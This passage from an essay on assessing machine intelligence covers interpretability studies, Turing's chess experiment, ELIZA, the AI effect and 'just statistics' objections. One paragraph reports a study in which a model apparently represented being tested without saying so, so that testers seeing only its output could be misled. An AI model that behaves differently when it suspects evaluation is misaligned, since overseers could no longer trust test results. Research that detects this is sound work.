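Researchers have since found the trigonometric method in other kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. Multiplication on a loop was harder to explain. Networks learned it, but the usual analysis showed a dense mix of frequencies, which suggested that they had no simple method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the analysis, which used a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the corresponding tool for multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and they show that the networks turn the multiplication into addition.

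A loop of seven numbers shows how this is possible. When the powers of 3 are divided by 7, the remainders run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. Multiplying 2 by 6 on this loop amounts to adding their positions in the list, counting from 0. Their positions are 2 and 3, which add to 5, and the number at position 5 is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which also leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7.

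The network looked disorderly because researchers had described it in unsuitable terms, as with the black and white discs in Othello. Failing to find a tidy mechanism is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. The same task can also produce different mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which changing the training settings led networks to learn different circuits (sets of connected parts that together do a particular job) for modular addition.

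### Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Both of these networks did one narrow job. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron in such a model usually takes part in many unrelated jobs, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the model. It was built from 30 million components called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For a given input, the researchers used the substitute to chart which features influenced which others, then checked the chart by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

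When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently used the state as an intermediate step, though the chart also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

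To add 36 and 59, the model used two sets of features in parallel. One set estimated the sum as about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they produced 95. This works because any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5, so a rough estimate is enough.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no sum. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the team replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A model that had only memorised the answer to 36 + 59 would not be expected to use the same feature for a date.

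When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Nothing in the chart matched that method. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition in a separate way. A correct answer with a correct explanation is therefore poor evidence that the model used the method it describes.

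The researchers also gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Although the model produces one token at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the first word of the new line. This suggests that it prepared possible endings in advance instead of looking for a rhyme only at the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases.

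A system trained to predict the next token can therefore prepare for a word several tokens ahead. It is less clear how often it does so, because the team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model had not planned the others or the substitute lacked the relevant features. The team estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and say that even the successful charts capture only a small part of the mechanism. Their examples show that these mechanisms exist but do not measure how much of the model's behaviour depends on them.

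More recent tools aim to describe a model's internal activity directly in words. Gilestro reports a 2026 study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in which a trained system wrote such descriptions, and changes based on them altered the model's behaviour as predicted. Some descriptions indicated that the model was representing the possibility that it was being tested, although its output did not mention this. If so, a tester who sees only the output may not know whether the model would behave the same way outside a test.

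### Patchwork arithmetic and orbits without gravity

Other inspections have found less unified methods. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four language models, including two sizes of Llama 3, as they answered short problems such as 226 − 68. To find which parts mattered, they replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity during another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured the effect on the answer. In the smaller Llama model, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of its performance on problems it could solve. In the later layers, which produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

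Many of these neurons follow a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to the size of one of the numbers in the problem. The correct answer, 158, receives small increases from many neurons and ends up with the highest score, although no single neuron determines it. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to such patterns. They concluded that the models relied on a "bag of heuristics" rather than on memorised answers or a robust algorithm.

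The 91% figure depends on a fairly loose standard. The researchers chose the types of pattern by looking at the neurons, and they counted a neuron as matching a type if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the pattern predicted. The contrast between heuristics and an algorithm is also less sharp than it sounds, because the circle method adds up several imprecise scores too, and an estimate combined with a last digit gives the exact sum whenever the estimate is close enough. Generalisation depends on whether the pieces keep working together on new numbers. A rule that responds to answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a sum in the millions, while a person who knows how to carry can add numbers of any length, given enough time.

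These results concern models that answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. A 2026 model that works through a long sum digit by digit, or runs a calculator program, may get the right answer by a general method even if the network's immediate guesses come from a patchwork of narrower methods. Inspecting only the network would then miss part of the mechanism.

A physics experiment found a larger gap between a model's success and the mechanism expected to explain it. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict orbits and tested whether it had learned Newton's law. In their test, which they call an inductive bias probe, they give a trained model a small amount of data for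 a new task and examine how it extrapolates. Many rules fit a few examples equally well, so the way the model extrapolates shows which rules its earlier training has made it favor.

The model predicted the planets' paths very accurately. But when Vafa and colleagues had it predict forces, its extrapolations did not favour Newton's law, and a program that searched for a formula to fit its predictions produced a nonsensical force law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that the failure persisted with 20 billion training tokens and investigates the cause.

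This is good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee knowledge of the underlying law, but weaker evidence that the model had learned only surface regularities. Kepler's account of the orbits contained no law of gravity, and nobody thinks he lacked intelligence or knew nothing about planets. Vafa and colleagues ask what the model's expectations favour, if not Newton's mechanics. The answer matters because a compact description of orbits and a collection of local rules could both fail the test for Newton's law. The test also has practical value, because models that did better on such probes learned related tasks better.

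### Grades of understanding in a mixed system

Beckmann and Queloz argue that these findings need not conflict. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three grades of understanding by what a model connects.

| Grade | What the model connects | Example of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of the same thing | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge |
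| State of the world | Things and the facts about them, including facts that change | The Othello model's board |
| Principled | Many facts under one rule | The circle method for addition |

The bridge example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, another Anthropic model. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in it that responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The feature's strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The feature therefore affected the model's output as well as responding to its input.

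Some circuits fall between the grades of understanding. An induction head, for example, is a pair of components that continues a repeated pattern. If "Michael Jordan" occurs early in a text and "Michael" occurs again later, the first component has already marked "Jordan" as the word that came after "Michael", and the second finds the mark and raises the probability of "Jordan". The circuit also works on new random strings, so it does not depend on how often two words appeared together in the training data. Beckmann and Queloz do not count it as principled understanding because it does not connect facts, but it is a general procedure.

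In their view, a language model is a "motley mix" of such mechanisms, memorised passages and crude shortcuts. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude produces "basketball" partly through a route that starts from his name and partly through one that raises the probability of any sport. Researchers have also found a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms outweigh it when the premises are absurd. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit.

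An experiment by Merullo and colleagues suggests that a language model's recall and reasoning can be separated to some extent. They identified parameters that matter only for a few inputs and removed them. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything a language model does is recitation. It also makes a good test score harder to interpret, because the score could come from recall, reasoning or both.

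The scheme is weakest at its highest grade. A pocket calculator also applies one rule to endless sums, yet few people think it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that engineers put the rule into the calculator, whereas the network learned it from examples. But then much of the credit belongs to the learning process, which stopped when training ended. They themselves accept that the network's circuit is evidence of what psychologists call crystallised ability, the use of something already learned, but not of fluid ability, which means working out a new rule for a new problem.

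### When too many explanations fit

Keller and Eisenmann judge that current methods for inspecting language models still fall far short of explaining all their behaviour. Some researchers doubt that a full explanation is possible. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, quote Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago. Futrell and Mahowald reject this pessimism for language, where probes and interventions have already found the kinds of sentence structure that linguists describe. Hinton's point still applies to any ability for which nobody has a theory to compare with the network.

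The tools can also produce results that look meaningful but aren't. Beckmann and Queloz cite a study in which sparse autoencoders, the tool that revealed the bridge feature, found interpretable features even in networks with random parameters. Intervening on a network by fixing a feature at ten times its normal maximum puts the network into a state it never reaches by itself, so the effect may reveal little about how it normally works. Lindsey and colleagues had to use six times the normal activity to make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym. Smaller changes with specific, predicted effects, like the changes to single squares in Othello, are more convincing.

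Even a description that passes these checks may not be the only one that fits. A network that outputs "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on might compute "at least one is on, and not both" or "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". Both give the same answers, and a network with more components than it needs may contain activity that fits both descriptions. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that different circuits can fit the same model equally well by the usual standards, so finding one good explanation does not show that it is the right one.

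In the same year, Sutter and colleagues showed that almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm if the mapping between them can be as complicated as one likes. A researcher who claims that a network carries out an algorithm has to supply such a mapping, which says which activity corresponds to which step. For example, if a network has a different pattern of activity for each of a hundred inputs, a researcher can write a table that assigns to each pattern the value the chosen algorithm would have reached at that point. The network then supplies only a hundred distinct labels, because the algorithm is in the table.

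Hilary Putnam raised this difficulty in the 1980s, when he argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every finite computation if we can match its states to the computation's steps however we like. John Searle similarly argued that, under some mapping, the molecules in a wall are running a word-processing program. Most people take this as a reason to restrict which mappings count, not as evidence that walls run programs. Interpretability researchers restrict them by preferring linear probes, fixing the mapping before they intervene, and testing it on new cases. The Othello result survives these restrictions, unlike a mapping made up for a wall. But the preference for linear probes rests on a hypothesis about how networks store information, and a network could store something in a form that linear probes miss.

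Even a complete and correct account of a model's mechanism would leave open whether a mechanism of that kind amounts to intelligence. Beckmann and Queloz discuss an objection based on climate models. These simulate the atmosphere, so a classifier could detect jet streams in them, but nobody concludes that a climate model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the Othello model stores its board in a simple form, laid out somewhat like the real one, and uses it to choose moves. Using the stored board to choose moves does not distinguish the Othello model from a climate model, because altering the winds in a climate model's jet stream would also change its forecast.

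No accepted theory specifies what kind of processing makes a system intelligent, and Block's "richness" of processing is too vague to do so. Researchers have found mechanisms inside models that are clearly richer than the stored replies of his lookup-table machine. They have also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, like many people, uses a memorised table for one-digit sums, so the fact that a system uses lookup somewhere cannot be enough to rule out intelligence.

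### Weighing behaviour and mechanism together

Gilestro proposes treating inspection as a second source of evidence to be combined with behaviour. Gilestro thinks that ignoring mechanism, as Turing's test does, made sense in 1950 but now lets people disregard the mechanism when they are impressed by the behaviour and bring it up when they want to resist the conclusion. Probability theory requires them to say in advance what each finding is worth. Let B be the behavioural evidence, M the mechanistic evidence and I the hypothesis that the system is intelligent. Then

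P(I | B, M) ∝ P(B, M | I) × P(I)

This is the rule used in the earlier calculations of odds, with evidence about mechanism added. P(I) is the probability of intelligence before anyone looked at the evidence, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Gilestro also describes the proposal as setting a starting probability from the mechanism, then raising or lowering it according to behaviour. The two versions agree only if one judges the behaviour in light of the mechanism. For example, if researchers find the answers to a test stored inside a model, a pass on that test should not change the probability at all. Someone who used the stored answers only to lower the starting probability, and then gave the pass its usual weight, would overestimate the model.

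The method works well for narrow abilities. In the earlier example of a possible leak, passing the test left the odds that a model had the ability at about 1.6 to 1. Suppose researchers then look for a mechanism that would produce the ability. Because their tools often fail, they find a mechanism in only 25% of models that have the ability, and they mistakenly report finding one in 2.5% of models that don't. Assume that the inspection is independent of the leak. A positive finding is ten times as likely if the model has the ability, so it raises the odds to about 16 to 1. A negative finding lowers them only to about 1.2 to 1. These figures are invented, but with tools that give insight for about a quarter of inputs, finding a mechanism should count for much more than failing to find one.

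Gilestro uses the formula against critics who say that a machine lacks some essence of intelligence but do not say what difference the essence would make. If the same behaviour and mechanism are equally probable with and without the essence, no evidence can bear on whether it is present. This objection does not apply to critics who name a mechanism they would accept. Gilestro allows that knowledge of how a system was built is real evidence under the formula, and asks how much weight it should keep as other evidence accumulates. He imagines the same language model turning up in an alien probe, with no record of how it was made, and expects that many people would then think it more likely to be intelligent.

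For intelligence in general, it is hard to estimate P(M | I), the probability that an intelligent system would have the mechanism that researchers found. Suppose two people both put the odds that a model is intelligent at 9 to 1 in favour, based on its behaviour alone, and then learn that it works by a patchwork of different mechanisms. One thinks that intelligent systems are as likely to be patchworks as unintelligent ones, and stays at 9 to 1. The other thinks that intelligence needs unifying principles, judges a patchwork ten times less likely in an intelligent system than in an unintelligent one, and drops to slightly worse than even. They disagree only about how likely an intelligent system is to be a patchwork. To settle this, researchers would have to compare the mechanisms of many systems already known to be intelligent, but the only agreed examples are people and some animals, whose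 brains nobody can yet record or alter in as much detail as a model.

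## Why a machine seems less intelligent once it is explained

People often think less of a machine once they learn how it works, even if what they learn doesn't count against it. Turing described this reaction in *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to follow no plan, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because only one of them knows its rules.

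### Turing's chess experiment

Turing then described an experiment with three men, A, B and C. Few people had access to a computer in 1948, so he used what he called a paper machine, a person who follows written rules with pencil and paper. A and C are rather poor chess players, and B operates a paper machine that plays passable chess. C sits in a separate room and plays against either A or the paper machine. Turing thought C might find it quite difficult to tell which he was playing, and said he had tried a less tidy version of the experiment himself.

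Łupkowski (2019), in *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test*, points out that the chess test closely resembles the later imitation game, since both have hidden contestants and an inexpert judge. The chess judge had to be inexpert because a strong player would recognise the paper machine too easily. Turing later wanted each jury to judge many times, sometimes questioning a real person, so that jurors could not simply answer "machine" every time.

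B and C see the same moves, but B has carried out every rule that produced them, so he would presumably see clerical work where C sees an opponent. But knowing the rules may not completely remove the impression of an opponent. Turing, who was working on chess routines himself, still wrote that playing against a paper machine gives a distinct impression of facing "something alive".

### Does intelligence depend on the observer?

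Turing headed this part of his report "Intelligence as an emotional concept". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks he meant what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept, one that applies to a thing partly because of how suitable observers respond to it. Colour is the usual example. On a response-dependent account, something is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, reconstructs a similar principle for computers from Turing's papers:

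*A computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game.*

"Unrestricted" means that the interrogator can ask about almost anything, and "average" excludes experts on machines. The words "in the actual world" exclude Block's lookup-table machine, which nobody could build. The principle uses "if" and not "only if" because Turing allowed that an intelligent machine might fail the test.

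Proudfoot argues that this reading explains the design of the game. A machine does well if the interrogator often goes wrong, so the game measures the interrogator's response. Someone who only wanted to sample the machine's behaviour could have given it a list of problems, without any deception or hidden human contestant. She also cites a 1952 BBC discussion in which Turing agreed with the mathematician Max Newman that the test did not allow anyone to "go behind the scenes" and criticise the machine's method. Proudfoot takes this to count against Moor's view that the game provides evidence about inner processes. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, she goes further, arguing that if intelligence is an emotional concept, there is no observer-independent fact for such evidence to support.

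Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, argues that this does not make intelligence merely a matter of opinion, because only the responses of suitable observers count and Turing also gave the properties of the object a role.

One objection is that Turing's remark concerns what we *regard* as intelligent, which can differ from what is intelligent, just as a suitcase can seem heavier when we are tired without weighing more. The phrase "temptation to imagine" also sounds more like a warning about mistakes than a theory of what intelligence is.

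Block objects to any view that ties the nature of intelligence to human judgement. How easily a program fools people depends on how suspicious they are and how much they know about machines, and both can change. In an early public contest based on Turing's game, five of the ten judges took a version of Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program for a person. If average interrogators later became warier, the same program would stop meeting Proudfoot's condition.

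Turing's hidden human contestant offers some protection against judges who are inclined to see a mind behind any typed message, because they will see one behind both contestants' messages and still have to say which contestant is the machine. Choosing better judges would also help, but Block notes in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* that a definition of intelligence that specifies the judges' mental qualities no longer defines it in non-mental terms. Proudfoot can accept this, since an account of red may mention looking red, but she still has to explain why the average interrogator's response should determine whether a machine is intelligent.

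The comparison with colour makes this harder to explain, because a tomato still looks red to someone who has studied the physics of light, whereas a machine may stop looking intelligent to someone who has studied its program. Proudfoot's principle excludes such people. That is reasonable if experts would spot the machine by something irrelevant, such as its typing rhythm, but not if they have noticed that it cannot follow an argument. To tell these cases apart, we need an idea of intelligence that doesn't come from the average interrogator. Proudfoot may be right about what Turing meant, but Turing's remark is easier to defend as a claim about psychology.

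### How ELIZA worked

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described the same psychological effect when he published his program ELIZA. Once someone explains a program clearly, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away" (Weizenbaum, 1966). The observer thinks "I could have written that" and starts to see the program as a curiosity rather than as intelligent. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to reassess ELIZA in this way.

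Weizenbaum works through the program's reply to the sentence "You are very helpful", in which the only keyword is "you":

1. As it scans the sentence, the program swaps "you" for "I", which gives "I are very helpful".
2. It tries the first template listed under the keyword, which requires the words "I remind you of". The sentence does not fit.
3. It tries the next template, which is any words, then "I are", then any words. This fits, and leaves "very helpful" as the last part.
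4. It puts the last part into a stock reply that begins "What makes you think I am", and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

The next time a sentence fits this template, the program uses the next reply on its list, which begins "Does it please you to believe I am". The program does not use the meaning of "helpful", so someone who typed "You are a Tuesday" could get the reply "What makes you think I am a Tuesday".

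Other replies seem more perceptive. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user says early on that they came because their boyfriend made them. Much later, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. The program had found no keyword in "Bullies", so it reused an earlier sentence containing "my", which it had stored for such cases. A reader may well think ELIZA is suggesting that the boyfriend is a bully, but it is the reader who connects him with bullying.

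Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychiatrist because patients don't expect one to display ordinary knowledge. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Users credited ELIZA with background knowledge and reasoning in the same way, and some were very hard to convince that it was not human.

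Weizenbaum thought the crucial test of understanding was whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what someone says, not whether the listener can keep a conversation going. Suppose a man says he is not married and later speaks of his wife. A better program than ELIZA should tentatively infer that he is widowed or divorced. ELIZA could not, because it threw away nearly everything the user typed.

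### The AI effect

People stopped calling one program, ELIZA, intelligent. They also tend to stop saying that a whole task requires intelligence once machines can do it, a habit known as the AI effect. Turing described it in the BBC discussion of 1952, when he said that people admit a machine could do something but then say they would not call it thinking. The writer Pamela McCorduck traced the habit through the history of the field in *Machines Who Think* (1979). The computer scientist Larry Tesler expressed it as a rule that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chen and colleagues describe the same habit when they complain that critics retreat to a new hypothesis after each new success.

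Chess is the standard example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought but now realised that it didn't. Deep Blue won a full match the following year. It examined about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess.

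Hofstadter changed his mind for a good reason, since a narrow program had disproved his prediction about what it takes to win at chess. In terms of the odds used earlier, he had thought a program without general intelligence was very unlikely to beat a champion, and learned that it was quite likely to. Beating a champion at chess therefore became weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine. This doesn't show that Kasparov wasn't thinking, since different processes can produce the same moves, or that every chess program works as Deep Blue did.

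Newman described a more extreme chess program in the 1952 discussion. He said that someone could write, in about an hour, a routine that made the Manchester computer analyse every possible variation and find the best move, but that it would take thousands of millions of years to run. The routine would play perfectly, yet few people would call it intelligent. Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty. A program seems to deserve credit for finding good moves after examining only a small fraction of the possibilities, and programs differ greatly in how small a fraction they need.

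The AI effect is therefore sometimes a reasonable response to learning how a machine succeeded. It is unreasonable when people discount a task only because a machine succeeded at it, since then no machine achievement could count as evidence of intelligence.

### Experiments on seeing minds in things

Psychologists have tested part of Turing's remark, mostly with simpler objects than language models. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) reviews evidence that people attribute minds to things partly because they want to understand and predict them. In a 1944 study by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, all but one of the participants described a film of moving shapes as a human drama, with motives and feelings. In a 2003 study, people watched an electromagnet move marbles. Those who controlled the magnet rarely spoke of the marbles as having intentions, while those without control did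 so significantly more often.

Waytz and colleagues ran the most thorough set of experiments, which they published in 2010.

| What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Asked people how often their computers malfunctioned and how far the computers seemed to have minds | People with more faulty computers attributed more mind to them |
| Presented gadgets and robots that behaved predictably or unpredictably, in three studies | People attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones, and brain regions used in thinking about minds were more active |
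| Showed people videos of a robot and offered some of them, chosen at random, money for predicting its behaviour | People with the offer rated the robot as more humanlike |
| Had people describe two of four things, such as a puppy and a robot, in human terms and the other two objectively | People felt they understood and could predict the things they had described in human terms better |

The study of faulty computers shows only a correlation, and people may say that a computer has a mind of its own without meaning it. The experiment with payments is closer to Turing's claim. The offer of money changed the viewers' motives but not the robot, yet it affected how humanlike the robot seemed to them. In the last experiment, seeing a mind in something made it feel more manageable, which suggests why people do it. Waytz leaves open whether it also improves their predictions.

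These results concern humanlike qualities in general, and people can say that an alarm clock wants to annoy them without thinking it intelligent. The results also test only half of Turing's remark, because the researchers varied how predictable things were, not whether people knew their rules. Waytz leaves for future research whether a feeling of mastery has the reverse effect and leads people to see less mind. The evidence he offers for this effect comes from people with power over other people. A direct test would show all participants the same conversation with a program like ELIZA, explain its rules to half of them, and compare how intelligent the two groups rate the program.

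Using data from several countries and six further studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who knew less about AI were typically more open to using it. These people were also more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did things that seem to need human qualities. Differences in how capable people thought AI was did not explain this greater openness. Knowing less therefore made AI more impressive in one sense, but the findings don't show that it led people to overestimate AI's intelligence.

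The way a system is described can also change how much of a mind people think it has. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, Anthis and colleagues (2025) described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient (able to sense and feel) raised ratings of its mind more than describing it as autonomous did. The ratings covered thinking as well as emotion, so saying the AI could feel also affected how well people thought it could think. Participants may have just believed what the experimenters told them, but a company or a film could influence people in the same way without showing them anything the system had done.

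### What an explanation can refute

This psychology does not settle whether a particular machine is intelligent. A person may lose interest in a program for a bad reason and still be right that it understands nothing. An explanation of how a machine works is evidence against an ability only if the explanation would be less likely to be true of a machine that had the ability.

| What someone learns | Hypothesis it bears on | What follows |
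|---|---|---|
| ELIZA fills in templates attached to keywords | Its replies depend on what the user means | The hypothesis is false |
| Deep Blue wins mainly by fast search | Beating a chess champion takes general intelligence | The hypothesis is false |
| A small network does modular addition by combining turns round a circle | It only memorised the answers | The hypothesis is false, and the network deserves more credit |
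| Some mechanism produces a system's output | The system is intelligent | Nothing |

An explanation can thus raise an estimate of ability as well as lower it, as Nanda and colleagues' account of their addition network did.

Learning that a system has some mechanism does not change the odds that it is intelligent. It is certain to have one whether or not it is intelligent, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds would change only for someone who thought that intelligence works without any mechanism. In the 1952 discussion, Turing said that as soon as we can see cause and effect at work in a brain, we stop regarding it as thinking and see "unimaginative donkey-work". Since any successful explanation of a brain would produce this reaction, the reaction cannot be a reliable sign that a machine lacks intelligence.

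Unpredictability is no better a sign of intelligence, since dice are unpredictable too. Developers can make a language model's answers vary more by setting the program that picks each token to choose improbable ones more often. This may make the model seem livelier, but it doesn't add to what the network has learned.

One way to judge whether an explanation should lower our expectations of a system is to ask what else it predicts. The account of ELIZA's templates makes predictions that anyone can test: the program will treat "Tuesday" like "helpful" and will miss the contradiction in the story of the unmarried man's wife. "It is only a machine following a procedure" predicts no particular failure, so it gives no reason to expect less of the system.

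Like C, most people who use a language model see what it does but not the rules it follows. Nobody is yet in the position of B, who could write the rules down. Someone who stops thinking a model is intelligent after hearing that it predicts the next word has learned what it was first trained to do, but not the rules of its behaviour.

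## What "it is just statistics" can mean

Someone who calls a language model "just statistics" may mean any of five things. They may be describing the model's training method, its training data, its output, or the kind of calculation it performs. Or they may mean that the model has learned only string statistics, which are facts about which words occur near which others, and how often. The first four are largely accurate descriptions. Only the fifth is a direct claim that the model can't do something.

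| Claim | Is it true of 2026 systems? | What follows | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training objective is statistical | Yes for pretraining, and more loosely for later stages | Probable wording may pull a model away from the right answer | The training code |
| The training data are only text | Of some models, but not of all | The model learns about the world through what people wrote | A list of the training data |
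| The output is a probability distribution | Yes for the network, but an agent also runs programs and searches | The network never quite rules out any token | The last step of the program |
| The internal operations are plain arithmetic | Yes | Nothing about ability | A component that does something else |
| The system has learned only surface correlations | Not in general, though it is true of some performances | The system should fail wherever those correlations mislead | Success in such cases, or evidence that the system uses something else |

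Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use the label "Justaism" for remarks such as "just a next-token predictor" that don't specify what capacity the model lacks. They credit the label to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They don't apply it to critics who do specify a capacity, including those who find particular weaknesses in experiments and those who argue that form without meaning is not enough.

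### Four descriptions

Next-token prediction is a statistical objective, since its loss is −log p of the actual next token. Developers then train most models further on human ratings and checked answers, so Hussain and colleagues think it is now often wrong to say that models learn only to predict the next token. They add that pretraining still took the vast majority of data and computing in 2025. Testers can use the objective to anticipate some errors, such as GPT-4's trouble decoding improbable sentences, but these predictions don't establish what the model can do on other tasks.

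The description "only text" no longer fits every system. Claude 3 Sonnet could process pictures in 2024, and when developers train a model on whether its code runs, the computer provides information that no author wrote down. Where the description does fit, it supports a conclusion about understanding only if we add another premise, such as that nobody could learn meaning from form alone. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defend that premise with a story about an octopus that taps an undersea cable.

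The probability that a language model outputs for a word doesn't show how the model computed it. Similarly, two weather forecasters may both announce a 70% chance of rain, one after looking up how often it has rained on that date and the other after simulating the atmosphere.

The claim that no amount of arithmetic could add up to thought is an objection to every computer, including one whose rules a programmer wrote by hand, so it is not specific to statistics. Spreadsheets, chess programs and proof-checkers also work by simple operations on numbers.

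Hussain and colleagues discuss a related remark, "it's just a machine", which in its strongest form means that cognition is human by definition. They accept this position as logically valid but think it is unproductive. They compare it with the study of animals, where researchers gained a good deal by recognizing in other species capacities that people had thought uniquely human. A more moderate critic may ask only for a high standard of evidence, because people so readily credited programs like ELIZA with thought. Hussain and colleagues reply that people also have the opposite habit of treating their own minds as exceptional. Both habits are reasons to specify in advance which form of cognition is in question and what would count as having it.

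### Simple objectives and complicated systems

"It's just a next-token predictor" is perhaps the most common form of Justaism, and it relies on the assumption that a simple objective produces a simple system. To expose this assumption, Hussain and colleagues describe human beings as "just next-child producers". Natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes. That objective is about as simple as predicting a word, yet it led to creatures that can do geometry.

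They also point out some limits of the comparison. Our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than web text, and our ancestors had to compete for resources. Evolution may therefore have encouraged intermediate aims that favour thought more than word prediction does. Another limit is that evolution's objective also led to bacteria and moss. The analogy refutes the claim that a simple objective must give a simple system, but it is no evidence that next-token prediction gives an intelligent one.

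Language models are a closer case. The word-pair table and the neural network have the same objective, so a person can't tell from the objective alone which of the two they have.

Prediction may reward more than association. Suppose, for example, that the training text contains 4,718 + 2,965 = 7,683, and a model predicts the answer one digit at a time. If it treats all ten digits as equally likely, its loss is −log 0.1, or 2.3, for each digit and 9.2 for all four. If it could add, and gave each correct digit a probability of 0.99, its total loss would be 0.04. Training therefore moves the parameters towards addition, and also towards anything else that lowers the loss, including the combination of rough estimates that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3.

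Hussain and colleagues suggest that the same pressure could apply to aims, because people had reasons for writing what they wrote, and a model that captured those reasons would predict their words better. This is a good argument for looking for such learning, but it doesn't show that any model has done it. Hussain and colleagues leave open how far next-token prediction enables or prevents cognition.

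### Chomsky's two sentences

The idea that statistics capture only the surface of language owes much to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who compared two strings of words in *Syntactic Structures* (1957):

1. Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
2. Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" makes sense, but English speakers recognise the first as grammatical and the second as a jumble. Chomsky thought it fair to assume that no part of either string had ever occurred in English. Any statistical model would then have to reject both as equally "remote" from English, according to the passage quoted in *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, an encyclopedia article. On this argument, speakers' knowledge of grammar must consist of something other than a statistical model, since they can tell the two apart.

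This follows if a model judges a string only by how often it has occurred. *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that*, an essay on the history of language processing, treats the argument as being about scarce data, because neither string occurs in any sample. The same problem arose with *cat ran* and the nine-word text about the dog and the cat.

A model can avoid the difficulty by learning which words behave alike. Suppose it has grouped words into classes based on other sentences and estimated how often one class follows another. The figures here are invented.

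| Grammatical string | Probability | Reversed string | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| adjective, then adjective | 0.1 | adverb, then verb | 0.2 |
| adjective, then noun | 0.7 | verb, then noun | 0.1 |
| noun, then verb | 0.2 | noun, then adjective | 0.01 |
| verb, then adverb | 0.1 | adjective, then adjective | 0.1 |
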